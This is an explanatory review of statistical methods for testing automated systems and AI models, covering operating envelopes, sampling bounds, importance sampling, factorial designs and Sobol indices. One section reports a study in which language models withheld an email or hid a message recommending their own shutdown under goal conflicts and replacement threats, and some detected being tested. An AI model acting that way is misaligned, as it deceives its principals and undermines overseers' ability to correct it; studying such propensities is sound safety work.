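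The number of classes grows quickly, and one response is to start with a very small part of the domain. Schäfer and Cichon (2025) did this in *Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes* for a shunting locomotive in a simulated copy of the Munich North railway yard. They restricted the yard first to its arrival tracks and then to a single route from a dead-end track to track 112. They limited the conditions to sunny, clear weather with little wind, between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m. They kept only the locomotive's simplest task, driving to the track and stopping there, and left out coupling to other vehicles.

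The locomotive's software, KaITrain, uses laser scans to detect whether anything is in the way, without identifying it, so Schäfer and Cichon replaced people, animals and lost cargo with cubes. They divided the route into four stretches, starting a new one wherever signals or switches changed what the locomotive had to deal with. They placed the cube on either the locomotive's own track or a neighbouring one, which gave eight variants. Each variant had seven runs, one without a cube and six with cubes whose edges ranged from 0.5 to 3 metres in half-metre steps, for a total of 56. Adding three kinds of weather and four times of day would have raised the total to 672.

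These few runs exposed several faults. The software recognised cubes of up to almost 2 metres but, with its default settings, failed to group the laser points from larger ones into an object. On curves it stopped for cubes that weren't in its way, because its map used only 27 points for the whole 1.5 km route and put the track in slightly the wrong place. With no obstacle ahead, it entered track 112 and kept going, because its developers hadn't programmed it to stop at a destination.

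The conditions were about as easy as the yard offers, so bad weather can't explain the faults. The failure with large cubes also supports Ryan and McDermid, because a tester looking for the hardest case would naturally choose the smallest obstacle. Schäfer and Cichon suggest that plain shapes could stand in for most obstacles, so testers wouldn't have to list them all. Their runs don't establish this, because they included no person, animal or other realistic shape for comparison. The runs also don't give a failure rate for the yard, because obstacles there don't come in seven equally common sizes.

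### Declaring the scope of a language model

Developers of language models seldom have an ODD, but *Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology* (Hollek, Zargham and Kumar, 2026) proposes something similar. Subject experts describe the field in an ontology. The evaluators then write down who will use the system and what is out of scope, and declare an *operational envelope*, the range of behaviour they will accept under those assumptions. They break each requirement into criteria that a grader can mark "yes", "no" or "cannot be determined" from a single response.

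Their hypothetical example is a chatbot that answers the public's questions during a measles outbreak, with facts taken from a real outbreak in 2019. "Do not increase transmission risk" is too vague to grade, so they derive more specific criteria from it. One is that the chatbot must ask about vaccination if it doesn't know whether the user has had the vaccine. Another is that it must decline questions about other diseases, so the testers also ask about pneumonia. They record whether the chatbot declines, but they don't grade any advice it gives on pneumonia, since that lies outside the envelope.

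Declining a question is the chatbot's equivalent of a self-driving car pulling over. It may be harder to test, because users go outside the chatbot's scope without noticing. The question of whether a rash is measles or chickenpox, for example, is right on the boundary, and evaluators have to decide how the chatbot should respond before anyone can grade its answer.

To report how much of the envelope they have tested, Hollek and colleagues give each criterion *a* a weight *w*(*a*) according to how much harm a bad answer could do. Coverage is then the share of the total weight that belongs to criteria with a recorded judgement:

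C = Σ<sub>a covered</sub> w(a) / Σ<sub>all a</sub> w(a)

Suppose the vaccination question has a weight of 3 and two other criteria have a weight of 1 each. Testers who check only the vaccination question have covered 60% of the envelope, whether or not the chatbot passed. Hollek and colleagues report the results separately from coverage, so that a system can't look good by passing everything in a small tested part. This is a useful safeguard, but a criterion counts as covered after one judgement, even if that judgement is "cannot be determined". Full coverage could mean that the testers tried one prompt per criterion.

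Operating conditions may be hard to declare in some settings. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) considers applying the ODD to AI agents that help military commanders plan and coordinate. It notes that developers can largely state a driving ODD in advance in terms of weather, road classes and speeds, but argues that a comparable specification is much harder for a command setting because there is an opponent. Unlike the weather, an opponent who learns which conditions the testers covered has a reason to create others.

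Dividing the setting into classes is also difficult. In one scenario from Richard and colleagues, an agent proposes reassigning two units: a maintenance unit, and the unit screening the main force an hour before it moves. A tester who sorts actions by type would put both proposals in the class "reassign a unit" and try only one, although the second could leave the main force exposed. The class fails Wiesbrock's rule, and it's hard to see how anyone would list all the distinctions needed to fix it. Richard and colleagues therefore suggest that testers limit their claims to a particular role, such as giving advice, under stated assumptions, and sample within those limits. They base their argument on a review of documented testing practices, not on trials of such agents, so it's still unclear how far a narrower role solves the problem.

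### Why a list of conditions needs frequencies

Hollek and colleagues weight their criteria by how bad a failure would be, not by how often the situation arises. A developer therefore can't use a pass rate over these criteria to estimate how many users will get a bad answer unless the testers also know how often each condition occurs.

Wiesbrock shows how much the mix of test pictures can change measured accuracy, using an image classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. The supplier promises a German customer 90% accuracy, and the customer hires two testers. The first tests it on 900 pictures of cats and 100 of dogs and measures 94%. The second uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%. Although both worked carefully, the first would accept the classifier and the second would reject it. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy in use is (4 × 95% +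 3 × 85%) / 7 = 90.7%.

Either tester could have reached 90.7% by weighting the results for cats and dogs by their real shares. But weighting doesn't make up for missing data. The first tester's figure for dogs comes from only 100 pictures, so the weighted result has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. With 1,000 pictures in the real proportions, the standard error would be about 0.9 points. Even that is too large to establish that the accuracy is above 90%.

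The pedestrian detector's overall miss rate comes from the same calculation:

0.68 × 1% + 0.17 × 3% + 0.12 × 2% + 0.03 × 20% = 2.03%

Testers who ran the same number of trials in each of the four conditions and took the plain average would report 6.5%. Wiesbrock objects to basing accuracy figures on test sets built to cover combinations because of results like this.

Declaring how often each factor occurs is not enough, as the earlier example with rain only by day showed, because the miss rate also depends on how often the factors occur together. If rainy nights make up a share *x* of encounters, the miss rate is 1.55% + 16%·*x*, which reaches 3.95% if rain falls only at night.

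### Building the distribution

For four conditions, testers could look up or count how often each combination occurs. A railway has far too many combinations for that. Statisticians often describe the distribution of such combinations with a *Bayesian network*, which gives each factor a table of probabilities for every combination of the factors it depends on. Wiesbrock thinks these tables become unmanageable for a realistic ODD, because splitting one class forces engineers to rewrite many entries. He proposes *probabilistically extended ontologies*, for which engineers supply only two kinds of information and an algorithm calculates the rest.

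The engineers begin with the *marginal distribution* of each factor, which is how often each of its values occurs regardless of the other factors. Weather services can provide how often it rains or is foggy in Germany over a year. Each season has a probability of 0.25. Wind speeds follow a known family of curves, so the engineers can enter the curve once and have software calculate the probability of "strong wind" for any threshold they choose. They also add factors that explain why others occur together. Season, for example, explains why snow and a low sun tend to coincide, since both are typical of winter.

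The engineers then state the dependencies between conditions. Some are logical, such as that it doesn't snow in warm weather. If it is cold half the time and it snows a tenth of the time, it must snow during a fifth of the cold periods and none of the warm ones. Others are looser, such as that temperature usually rises towards midday and then falls. For this one, the engineers draw a curve *F* that gives a typical temperature for each time of day *t*. Many joint distributions have the right marginals for temperature and time, and the algorithm selects the one with the smallest average distance between the temperature *T* and the curve, written E|*T* − *F*(*t*)|. This is an optimal transport problem, which standard software can solve.

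Real temperatures stray from any such curve, so Wiesbrock adds a noise setting, β. The algorithm weights each pair of classes *i* and *j* in proportion to exp(−β(*i* − *j*)²), so pairs further apart get less weight, and then rescales the weights until the marginals are correct again. A high β keeps the values close to the curve. As β approaches zero, the two factors become independent.

This setting can greatly change the calculated miss rate. Suppose an engineer tells the algorithm that rain goes with night and allows no noise. The algorithm will put all the rain at night, and the detector's calculated miss rate will be 3.95%. With maximum noise, it will treat rain and night as independent, and the rate will be 2.03%, even though both models have exactly the right amounts of rain and darkness. Wiesbrock suggests checking the stated dependencies against data with correlation tests, and an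 engineer should probably start with any pair of factors that might make each other worse. He also argues that even a rough model of the real mix is better than none. That seems right for estimating an average, but a limit on the rate of a rare failure can depend on a single combination whose frequency is badly estimated.

Once the distribution is complete, the testers draw abstract test cases at random according to their probabilities and turn each into a concrete one. They can also reuse results from older tests by assigning each test to its class and weighting the results, as in the example of the tester with too many cats. Weighting doesn't help with a class that has no tests, so that class's share of use adds to the uncertainty, according to the earlier bound for untested conditions.

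### How many tests are enough

Random sampling also lets testers calculate when to stop. If the measured failure rate is *p̂* and they want a 95% confidence interval that extends a distance *d* on either side of it, Wiesbrock's approximation for the number of tests is

n ≥ (1.96 / d)² · p̂

The system passes if *p̂* is below the permitted rate by more than *d*. If the measured miss rate is 2%, showing that the detector misses fewer than 3% of pedestrians requires a *d* of at most one percentage point, which takes about 770 encounters. Showing a rate below one in ten thousand when the measured rate is half that takes about 77,000. Testers have to fix the number of encounters in advance, because if they stop as soon as the result looks good, a bad system has many chances to pass by luck.

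If *n* tests produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate *p* is about 3/*n*. This comes from setting the earlier formula for the chance of *n* clean tests, (1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup>, equal to 5% and solving for small *p*, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Showing a limit of 1% therefore takes about 300 clean tests. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*, so showing 1% then takes about 470 tests in total. The rule assumes that testers drew the tests from the real mix of operating conditions and that the tests are independent, so 300 frames from one video of one pedestrian are closer to one test than to 300.

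A limit on the average failure rate may also not be what people want. Wiesbrock imagines a train that must miss at most 1 in 100 million people. It misses 1 in 10 billion light-skinned people and 2 in 100 million dark-skinned people. If both groups are equally common, the average roughly meets the requirement, but the train misses dark-skinned people twice as often as allowed. He therefore wants testers to show that the limit holds for each group, with other conditions occurring as often as they do for that group. By the 3/*n* rule, this would take 300 million tests without a miss for each group.

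Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation made the best-known calculation of this kind in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that automated cars had no higher a death rate, developers would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by the human rate). A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. To estimate the automated cars' death rate to within 20%, developers would have to drive them 8.8 billion miles, which also follows from Wiesbrock's formula. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers would need evidence besides test driving.

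Commercial services have since covered distances that looked remote in 2016. The robotaxi company Waymo counted 127 million miles without a human driver up to September 2025. Even if no one had died, that distance would put the upper limit on the death rate at about 2.4 per 100 million miles, more than twice the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used. Limits on more common events take far fewer miles to establish. Three million miles without a particular type of crash are enough to show that it happens less than once per million miles. But the cars drove those 127 million miles in particular cities and with successive versions of the software, so the total doesn't exactly describe how safe the cars would be in a new city or with the latest version.

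### Testing rare conditions more often

Most randomly drawn tests are uneventful, and testers would rather spend their time where failures are likely. With *importance sampling* they can do so and still estimate the rate in use. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability of situation *x* in use and *q*(*x*) its probability in the tests. Let *F*(*x*) be 1 if the system fails in *x* and 0 if it doesn't. The estimate from *n* tests is

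R̂ = (1/n) Σ<sub>i</sub> F(x<sub>i</sub>) · p(x<sub>i</sub>) / q(x<sub>i</sub>)

The more the testers oversample a situation, the less each failure in it counts. If half of the detector's trials are on rainy nights, which make up 3% of use, each miss there counts as 0.03 / 0.5 = 0.06 of a miss. The estimate is correct on average as long as *q* is above zero wherever the system can fail.

How much this reduces the number of trials depends on where the failures are. If the testers give each of the detector's four conditions a quarter of the trials, they need about 18% more trials than with ordinary random sampling to reach the same precision. This is because they run too few on dry days, when the detector rarely misses but most encounters take place. The best possible mix would reduce the number of trials by only about 20%, and the testers would need to know the miss rates already to find it.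 But if a better detector missed pedestrians only on rainy nights, still at 20%, testing only on rainy nights would cut the number of trials by a factor of about 41. If the testers did this with the original detector, they would estimate the miss rate at 0.6% instead of 2.03% and would have no sign that anything was wrong.

Serious crashes are more like the second detector, because nearly all of them arise from a few rare moments. In the *Nature* paper *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained simulated drivers to make dangerous manoeuvres around the tested car at selected moments and to drive normally otherwise. A neural network learns little about crashes from ordinary driving, so they removed the uneventful moments from the training data and connected the critical ones. They then weighted each crash by how likely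 the same manoeuvres would be in normal traffic. They tested a real automated car on test tracks with virtual traffic around it, and reported that the method made evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

Those weights come from a model of how people normally drive. If sudden lane changes are half as common in the model as they are on real roads, the estimated rate of crashes that begin with one will be half the true rate, however many tests the developers run. The method requires fewer test runs but still needs good data on ordinary traffic.

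In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton used importance sampling to estimate how often small language models would produce a particular output too rare to find by random sampling. They searched for inputs that made the output likely and weighted the results. This worked better than extrapolating from the models' internal activity on ordinary inputs, and both methods beat plain sampling. Wu and Hilton defined the distribution of inputs themselves, so they knew *p*(*x*) exactly. A chatbot developer would have to estimate it first, for example from replayed user traffic.

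## Finding the main effects and interactions

All of these estimates depend on a list of the right factors. The detector's testers could weight rainy nights by their 3% share only because they already knew to record rain and darkness. Testers of a new system have to find out which factors matter by varying them and comparing the results.

Changing one factor at a time can miss interactions. In dry daylight the detector misses 1% of pedestrians. Night alone raises this to 3%, and rain alone raises it to 2%. Adding the two increases gives an expected miss rate of 1 + 2 + 1 = 4% on rainy nights, but the true rate is 20%. Working with odds (misses divided by detections) still gives an estimate that is far too low. Night multiplies the odds of a miss by about 3.1 and rain by about 2.0, and applying both gives a miss rate of 5.9%.

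In *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, Sawada and Kasahara (2026) tested six neural networks that control a simulated robot arm. They chose 400 starting situations and disturbed each in six ways: camera position, lighting, the arm's starting position, image quality, accuracy of movement and the wording of the instruction. They applied each disturbance alone and then all six together at the same strengths. With the mildest disturbances, one network, VLA-JEPA, failed 13% of the combined runs, and three quarters of those failures came in situations where it had passed all six single tests.

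Some of those failures may be bad luck, because VLA-JEPA chooses its actions partly at random. Sawada and Kasahara repeated the runs and found similar rates, but random failures would also recur at a similar rate. Their results for OpenVLA-OFT, which has no such randomness, are more convincing. At medium strength, it passed all the single tests but failed the combined one in 13.5% of situations, and did the reverse in 13.75%. The overall success rate was almost exactly as expected from the single tests, even though the result changed in more than a quarter of situations.

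### Factorial designs

In a *factorial design*, testers try every combination of the factors' values. Two factors with two values each need four conditions, and the detector's miss rates in them give three effects:

| Effect | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main effect of night | [(3 − 1) + (20 − 2)] / 2 | 10 points |
| Main effect of rain | [(2 − 1) + (20 − 3)] / 2 | 9 points |
| Interaction | [(20 − 2) − (3 − 1)] / 2 | 8 points |

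Night adds 2 points in dry weather and 18 in rain, so its main effect is the average of the two, 10 points, and the interaction is half the difference, 8 points. Rain adds 1 point by day and 17 at night, which gives the same interaction, since (17 − 1) / 2 is also 8. Some researchers define the interaction as the whole difference, which is 16 points for the detector. *Don't Regenerate, Debug* (2026), which compares two ways of repairing program code with two language models, uses this definition.

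The three effects and the average of the four rates, 6.5%, contain all the information in the original figures. If N is +1 at night and −1 by day, and R is +1 in rain and −1 in dry weather, then

miss rate = 6.5 + 5N + 4.5R + 4NR

For rainy nights, this gives 6.5 + 5 + 4.5 + 4 = 20%. Without the last term, it gives 16% for rainy nights and an impossible −3% for dry daylight.

Night has a main effect of 10 points in the test but adds only 4.4 points in use, because the design gives rain and dry weather equal weight and rain is rarer in use. Factorial effects therefore help testers decide what to include, but not estimate the miss rate.

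They also need enough trials to tell an interaction from chance. With 400 trials in each of the four conditions, each effect has a standard error of about 1.2 points, which is small enough to detect an interaction of 8 points but not one of 1 point.

Factorial designs are just as useful for language models. *The Interlocutor Effect* (2026) examines whether a model leaks more personal data to another AI agent than to a person. Agents usually exchange data in a structured format such as JSON, while people read ordinary text. If testers compared only a person reading text with an agent reading JSON, they couldn't tell whether the recipient or the format caused any difference. The experiment therefore also includes a person who receives JSON and an agent that receives text.

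### Fractional designs and aliasing

A full factorial design soon becomes impractical because there are too many combinations to test. *Observation-Driven Configuration of Complex Software Systems* (Sage, 2003) describes work on a directory server with hundreds of settings. Testing every combination of ten settings with four values each would have taken almost sixty years, at half an hour per combination. Testers can instead run a carefully chosen subset of the combinations, called a *fractional factorial design*.

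Suppose the testers of the detector also wonder about dirt on the windscreen, but can afford only four of the eight combinations. They code each factor as +1 or −1 and set dirt to the product of the other two:

| Night | Rain | Dirt (night × rain) | Miss rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | 1% |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | 3% |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | 2% |
| +1 | +1 | +1 | 20% |

In this example dirt has no effect at all. But the two runs with a dirty windscreen average 10.5% and the two with a clean one average 2.5%, so the testers calculate a main effect of 8 points for dirt. It is really the interaction between night and rain. As NIST's *Confounding (also called aliasing)* explains, a design that sets a third factor to the product of the first two can't separate the third factor's main effect from their interaction. Statisticians call this *aliasing*. (NIST is the US National Institute of Standards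 and Technology.)

A developer who believed the result would fit a windscreen washer, and the system would still miss one pedestrian in five on rainy nights. The testers can find the mistake by running the other four combinations, in which dirt has the opposite value each time. In those four, dirt appears to reduce misses by 8 points. The average of +8 and −8 is zero, which is the real effect of dirt, and half the difference between them is 8 points, which is the interaction.

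Testing a larger fraction of the combinations makes the effects easier to tell apart. NIST gives an example of a *resolution IV* design with four factors in eight runs, half of the full sixteen. It separates main effects from interactions between two factors, but aliases some of those interactions with each other. The testers might see an effect of 8 points and not know whether it came from the interaction between night and rain or the one between dirt and clothing.

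A *resolution V* design also separates the two-factor interactions, provided that interactions of three or more factors are negligible. *Staged Factorial Screening for Budget-Constrained Micro-Pretraining* (2026) used one with sixteen runs to examine five choices in training small AI models, such as the depth of the network. It estimated only main effects from these runs and left interactions to a second experiment. That was sensible because estimating a mean, five main effects and ten two-factor interactions would use all the information in sixteen runs, leaving none to estimate the noise unless the researchers repeated some runs.

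*Plackett–Burman designs* reduce the number of runs further. *Causal inference of Plackett-Burman designs in applications* (2026) describes one that tested eleven factors in the production of drug-carrying particles in twelve runs. Each two-factor interaction shifts the estimated main effects of the nine other factors by a third of its size, so an interaction of 8 points would move each of those estimates up or down by about 2.7 points. These designs are therefore useful for choosing which factors to study next, but poor at ruling out interactions.

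### Screening with elementary effects

Many factors, such as rain or distance, have a range of values instead of two. In 1991 the statistician Max Morris proposed a cheap way to screen such factors. Testers rescale each factor to run from 0 to 1 and start from a random combination x. They move factor i by a step Δ and calculate its *elementary effect*, the change in the outcome f divided by the step:

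EE<sub>i</sub>(x) = [f(x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>i</sub> + Δ, …, x<sub>k</sub>) − f(x)] / Δ

Testers start from a random point, change one factor, leave it at its new value, and change the next, continuing until every factor has changed once. This takes k + 1 runs for k factors. They then repeat the procedure from other random starting points, so twenty factors and ten starting points take 10 × 21 = 210 runs. Each comparison still changes only one factor, but the others are at different values each time.

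For each factor, the testers calculate the mean and standard deviation of its elementary effects. A large mean indicates that the factor matters. A large standard deviation indicates that its effect depends on the other factors or on its own starting value. In the detector example, night has an effect of 2 points in dry weather and 18 in rain, so its mean is 10 and its standard deviation is 8. Rain has a mean of 9 and a standard deviation of 8. When each factor has only two values and the starting points are spread evenly over the conditions, Morris's method therefore recovers the main effects and the size of the interaction.

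Testers usually average the sizes of the effects and ignore their signs. Otherwise, a factor that adds 5 points in half the cases and subtracts 5 in the other half would appear to have no effect.

Morris intended the method for computer models that always give the same output for the same inputs. But the detector's miss rate is an average over many encounters, so each of the 210 runs might need hundreds of trials. If testers use too few, chance differences will increase the standard deviation and look like interactions.

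### Dividing up the variance

*Sobol indices*, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, measure how much of the variation in an outcome comes from each factor. They take account of how often the factor's values occur. For independent factors, the variance of the outcome Y is a sum of parts due to single factors, to pairs, to triples and so on:

Var(Y) = Σ<sub>i</sub> V<sub>i</sub> + Σ<sub>i&lt;j</sub> V<sub>ij</sub> + …

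The *first-order index* of a factor X<sub>i</sub> is its own part as a share of the total:

S<sub>i</sub> = Var(E[Y | X<sub>i</sub>]) / Var(Y)

To calculate it, testers average the outcome over all the other factors for each value of X<sub>i</sub>, then take the variance of those averages. The *total index* also includes every interaction in which the factor takes part:

S<sub>Ti</sub> = E[Var(Y | X<sub>~i</sub>)] / Var(Y)

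Here X<sub>~i</sub> means all the factors except X<sub>i</sub>. The total index is the average variance that remains when those factors are known. The difference S<sub>Ti</sub> − S<sub>i</sub> measures the strength of X<sub>i</sub>'s interactions, as *Sensitivity-driven Adaptive Contention Window Optimization for IEEE 802.11 based V2I Networks* (2026) notes in a study of wireless links between vehicles and roadside equipment.

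For the detector, Y is the miss rate in each condition and its average in use is 2.03%. The variance, in squared percentage points, is

0.68(1 − 2.03)² + 0.17(3 − 2.03)² + 0.12(2 − 2.03)² + 0.03(20 − 2.03)² = 10.57

The average miss rate is 5.55% at night and 1.15% by day, a difference of 4.4 percentage points. Since 20% of encounters happen at night, the main effect of night contributes 0.2 × 0.8 × 4.4² = 3.10 to the variance, or 29% of the total. The main effect of rain contributes 0.15 × 0.85 × 4.2² = 2.25, or 21%. The remaining 5.22, about 49%, comes from the interaction. The total index is about 79% for night and 71% for rain. These sum to more than 100% because both include the interaction.

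If night and day were equally common, and so were rain and dry weather, the split would be 41% night, 33% rain and 26% interaction. The indices depend on both the detector and the mix of conditions, so testers who move the detector to a rainier city have to recalculate them. If rain and night tended to occur together, the variance wouldn't divide up this simply.

The testers also have to use average miss rates, not single trials, because whether the detector misses a particular pedestrian is mostly chance. The four conditions explain only about 5% of the variance between single trials. *A stochastic dose-response framework for environmentally persistent pathogens* (2026) deals with the same problem in a simulation of infection by averaging repeated runs at each combination of values before calculating the indices.

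According to *Parametric Sensitivity Analysis* (2025), a factor's first-order index is the share of variance that would disappear, on average, if testers fixed that factor. If the index is low, testers who can control or measure only one factor more precisely should probably choose a different one, but they can't conclude that the low-index factor is harmless.

Suppose a detector misses 10% of pedestrians whose clothes match the background in brightness, and no others. Dark and light clothes are equally common, and so are dark and light backgrounds. The detector then misses 5% of people in dark clothes and 5% of people in light clothes, so clothing has a first-order index of zero. A tester who used only dark backgrounds and light clothes would find no misses. But the total index of clothing is 100%, because for any given background, the clothes determine whether the miss rate is 10% or zero.

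Only a low total index justifies fixing a factor. If the index is zero, the factor makes no difference anywhere in the tested range, except perhaps in cases with zero probability. If it is small, fixing the factor causes a small error on average. When testers fix the factor at a randomly chosen value, the expected squared error is 2 × S<sub>Ti</sub> × Var(Y). Given the detector's variance, a total index of 1% means a typical error of about half a percentage point in a condition's miss rate. That may be too much for a detector whose overall miss rate is 2%.

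The usual sampling method for estimating Sobol indices takes N(d + 2) runs for d factors, where N is often in the thousands. That many runs are easy to do with a formula but too many for a test track. Testers can therefore use Morris's method to discard the factors that clearly have no effect, then calculate Sobol indices for the rest, usually in simulation.

### Which sensor effects a radar simulation needs

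The same methods can show which details of a simulated sensor matter. Detailed simulation of radio waves is slow, so in *A Sensitivity Analysis Approach for Evaluating a Radar Simulation*, Ngo, Bauer and Resch (2020) looked for the radar effects that influenced the system under test, hoping to keep those and save time on the others. The system was an algorithm that groups individual radar detections into objects.

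They began with a real test in which a car drove a figure of eight in front of a parked car with a radar. They recreated it in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and varied six parameters within ranges typical of car radars: the random noise, the receiver's noise figure, the antenna's gain, the overall signal loss, an offset to the probability of detection, and the average strength of the target's reflection. For each of 390 combinations, they ran the algorithm on the simulated detections and measured how far its estimate of the car's centre was from the estimate it made with real data.

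Ngo and colleagues calculated the indices with the Fourier amplitude sensitivity test, which involves varying each parameter at its own frequency and looking for that frequency in the output. No parameter had a dominant first-order index. The random noise and the noise figure each accounted for 10–20% of the variance. Every parameter had strong interactions, so Ngo and colleagues concluded that they couldn't neglect any of the six. A team looking only at first-order indices might have dropped one or two of the weaker parameters.

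Which parameter mattered most also depended on whether they summarised a drive by its smallest, average or largest error over all frames. The detection probability mattered most clearly for the smallest error, and signal loss for the average and the largest. They suspected that signal loss scored highly because they had given it too wide a range, from 0 to 20 decibels. The strength of the reflection had the least influence on the largest error, but they took this as a sign that their model of reflections was too simple.

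Some of the apparent interaction may be noise, because the simulated detections were partly random and the total index counts random variation as well as real interactions unless researchers average it out. The study also covers only one manoeuvre and one fairly simple algorithm, and it left out the parameters of the scene itself. Its conclusion that nothing could be dropped is therefore weak evidence about other radar simulations, but researchers could use the same method to test those.

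### What changes a language model's behaviour

*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, applied a similar approach to language models on a much larger scale. It used 11 environments to study what makes models do things that people would disapprove of. In one, an employee asks an assistant to send an email opposing an urgent purchase of computer chips, and the assistant may fail to send it. In another, an assistant sorts messages for a chief executive and can hide one that recommends shutting the assistant down.

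They varied 12 factors independently. Some would matter to a model that was pursuing a goal, such as a threat to replace it or a conflict between its goal and the company's. Others would not, such as the date or the amount of irrelevant text. If an environment includes all the factors, they have about 7.4 million combinations. The researchers collected 628,653 samples from 23 models, an average of about 2,500 for each model in each environment, so they drew combinations at random and fitted a regression:

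log(odds of bad behaviour) = b + c<sub>1</sub>(F<sub>1</sub>) + … + c<sub>12</sub>(F<sub>12</sub>)

Each c<sub>i</sub> is the effect of one factor F<sub>i</sub>, and b is the starting level. The largest effects came from giving the model a goal, creating a conflict over goals, telling it not to misbehave, and telling it to act independently or to consult people. Where a stated goal or a goal conflict had a clear effect, the effect was in the expected direction 92% of the time. Factors of the first and second kinds explained behaviour about equally well.

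This regression has no interaction terms, so it assumes that a threat multiplies the odds of bad behaviour by the same amount whether or not the model also has a conflicting goal. The same assumption gave 5.9% instead of 20% for the detector on rainy nights. Testers can therefore use the results to decide which factors to include, but not to determine which combinations are dangerous.

The results show that effects can depend on the model and the environment. Irrelevant text made Anthropic's models behave worse and Meta's behave better, and had almost no effect on Google's. In the chip-purchase environment, several recent Claude models almost always sent the email unless there was a goal conflict. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the failures to send it may be benign, because the models often asked the user to clarify before going ahead.

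Bad behaviour was so rare at first that the researchers had to adjust the environments to produce it, which can create false effects. Suppose testers adjust an environment until a model misbehaves when threatened, then remove the threat and see less misbehaviour. They would expect some decrease even if the threat had no effect, because they stopped adjusting when the result with the threat was unusually high. Järviniemi and colleagues reduced this problem by trying each adjustment on random combinations of factors and on randomly chosen models. But they acknowledge that the environments remain less natural than real use, and that some models detected that they were being tested.

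### Whether only a few factors matter

Screening relies on *sparsity*, the assumption that a few effects explain most of the variation. It usually also relies on *hierarchy*, the assumption that main effects are more likely to matter than two-factor interactions, which are more likely to matter than interactions among more factors. The documentation for JMP, a statistics program, gives both as reasons why small screening designs work.

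There is some evidence for both assumptions. *CableTract* (2026) varied 20 parameters of a simulated farming robot in 10,752 runs and found that the top five explained about 80% of the variance in how much land it could work in a day. No single parameter dominated, since none had a total index above about 25%. In *Don't Regenerate, Debug*, the better repair method led by 22.2 points with one language model and 18.5 with the other, so the interaction between repair method and language model was small.

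Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested a language-model agent with all 32 combinations of five components (planning, tools, memory, structured reasoning and self-reflection) switched on or off. These components belong to the system rather than its environment, but the same statistics apply. On questions that require several pieces of information, main effects alone explained 92% of the variation in the score, and tools accounted for most of that. Adding all ten two-factor interactions made predictions for left-out combinations less accurate, because 32 results are too few to estimate so many effects reliably.

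Main effects can explain most of the variance and still predict some combinations badly. With equal weights, they explain 74% of the variance in the detector's miss rates, but they predict an impossible miss rate of −3% in dry daylight. In Liu's first set of runs, adding self-reflection lowered the score of an agent with only tools from 0.284 to 0.212, but raised the score of an agent with tools and structured reasoning from 0.217 to 0.271. Over ten repetitions, the first agent's score fell from 0.233 to 0.193 and the second's rose only from 0.215 to 0.220, so much of the apparent reversal was noise. Testers who search many combinations for the most surprising one can easily mistake noise for an interaction.

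Effects can also look sparse because testers vary the factors over too narrow a range. The car in the earlier example, which brakes from 50 km/h for a pedestrian 25 metres ahead, stops in time if the coefficient of friction is at least about 0.54. If testers vary friction only from 0.6 to 0.9, the car never hits the pedestrian, so friction has a total index of zero for whether a collision occurs. On wetter or icier roads, friction decides the outcome. Likewise, a test of the Munich locomotive with cubes of 0.5 and 1.5 metres would have found no effect of size, because its software failed only with cubes of about 2 metres or more.

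Even when tests cover the right range, an average can hide a rare failure. Suppose the pedestrian detector misses everyone in reflective work clothes, but only one encounter in 100,000 involves such a person. The total index of clothing is then about 0.9%, low enough that many testers would hold clothing constant. A random sample of 10,752 encounters, the number of runs in *CableTract*, would have about a 90% chance of including no such person, in which case the estimated index would be zero. To support a claim about each group or about a strict limit, testers have to look for rare failures directly, or use designs such as covering arrays, which guarantee that chosen combinations appear.

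An analysis can rank only the factors that the tests varied. Chen (2026) found an unlisted factor in software built around τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents help simulated customers (*When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*). To decide whether an agent has succeeded, τ-bench carries out the correct solution in the agent's database and compares the results, but it doesn't undo its changes afterwards. This causes no problems in τ-bench's own program, which never reads the database again. But Chen's program scored each conversation after it had ended, so it read the correct solution's data instead of the agent's.

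When Chen replayed 4,320 recorded conversations with a clean database, the success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. The correction lowered each agent's success rate by 24 to 34 points and changed which agent ranked first. The time of scoring mattered more than most factors a tester would think to vary. Chen found the error with checks that don't require a list of factors, such as confirming that scoring leaves the database unchanged and that an agent fails if it does nothing. Checks like these seem worth running before any factorial experiment.

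Testers sometimes list the right factor but barely change it in the input the system receives. In *Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance* (2026), researchers tested four robot-control networks in a normally lit room and then with less than a tenth of the light. The recorded images were barely darker, so the results are better evidence about the cameras than about the networks. A conclusion that the networks tolerate darkness might not hold with a different camera. Testers should measure a factor both where they set it and where the system receives it.

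Rankings also depend on the version of the system. Sage found that the effects of the directory server's settings varied with the version and the conditions of use. In Liu's experiment, adding self-reflection to tools lowered the score of an 8-billion-parameter model but raised that of a 70-billion-parameter one, though the second result comes from a single set of runs. The robot networks UniVLA and PredVLA had different main weaknesses. UniVLA succeeded in only 3.8% of runs with severe camera changes, compared with 88.8% with severe lighting changes, while PredVLA struggled most with reworded instructions.

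*An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026) examines the effect of reasoning effort separately for each of the two coding agents it tests, each task and each measure of success, with 18 runs in each of the eight groups. If the results were averaged over both agents, an effect of zero could mean that more effort helps one agent and harms the other.

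The comparisons between AI models don't include the same model before and after retraining, so they don't establish how often retraining changes the ranking of factors. But retraining can change much of what a network responds to, so testers have little reason to assume that an old ranking still holds. They could check it with a small screening experiment after each retraining, as long as they include the factors that had no effect last time.

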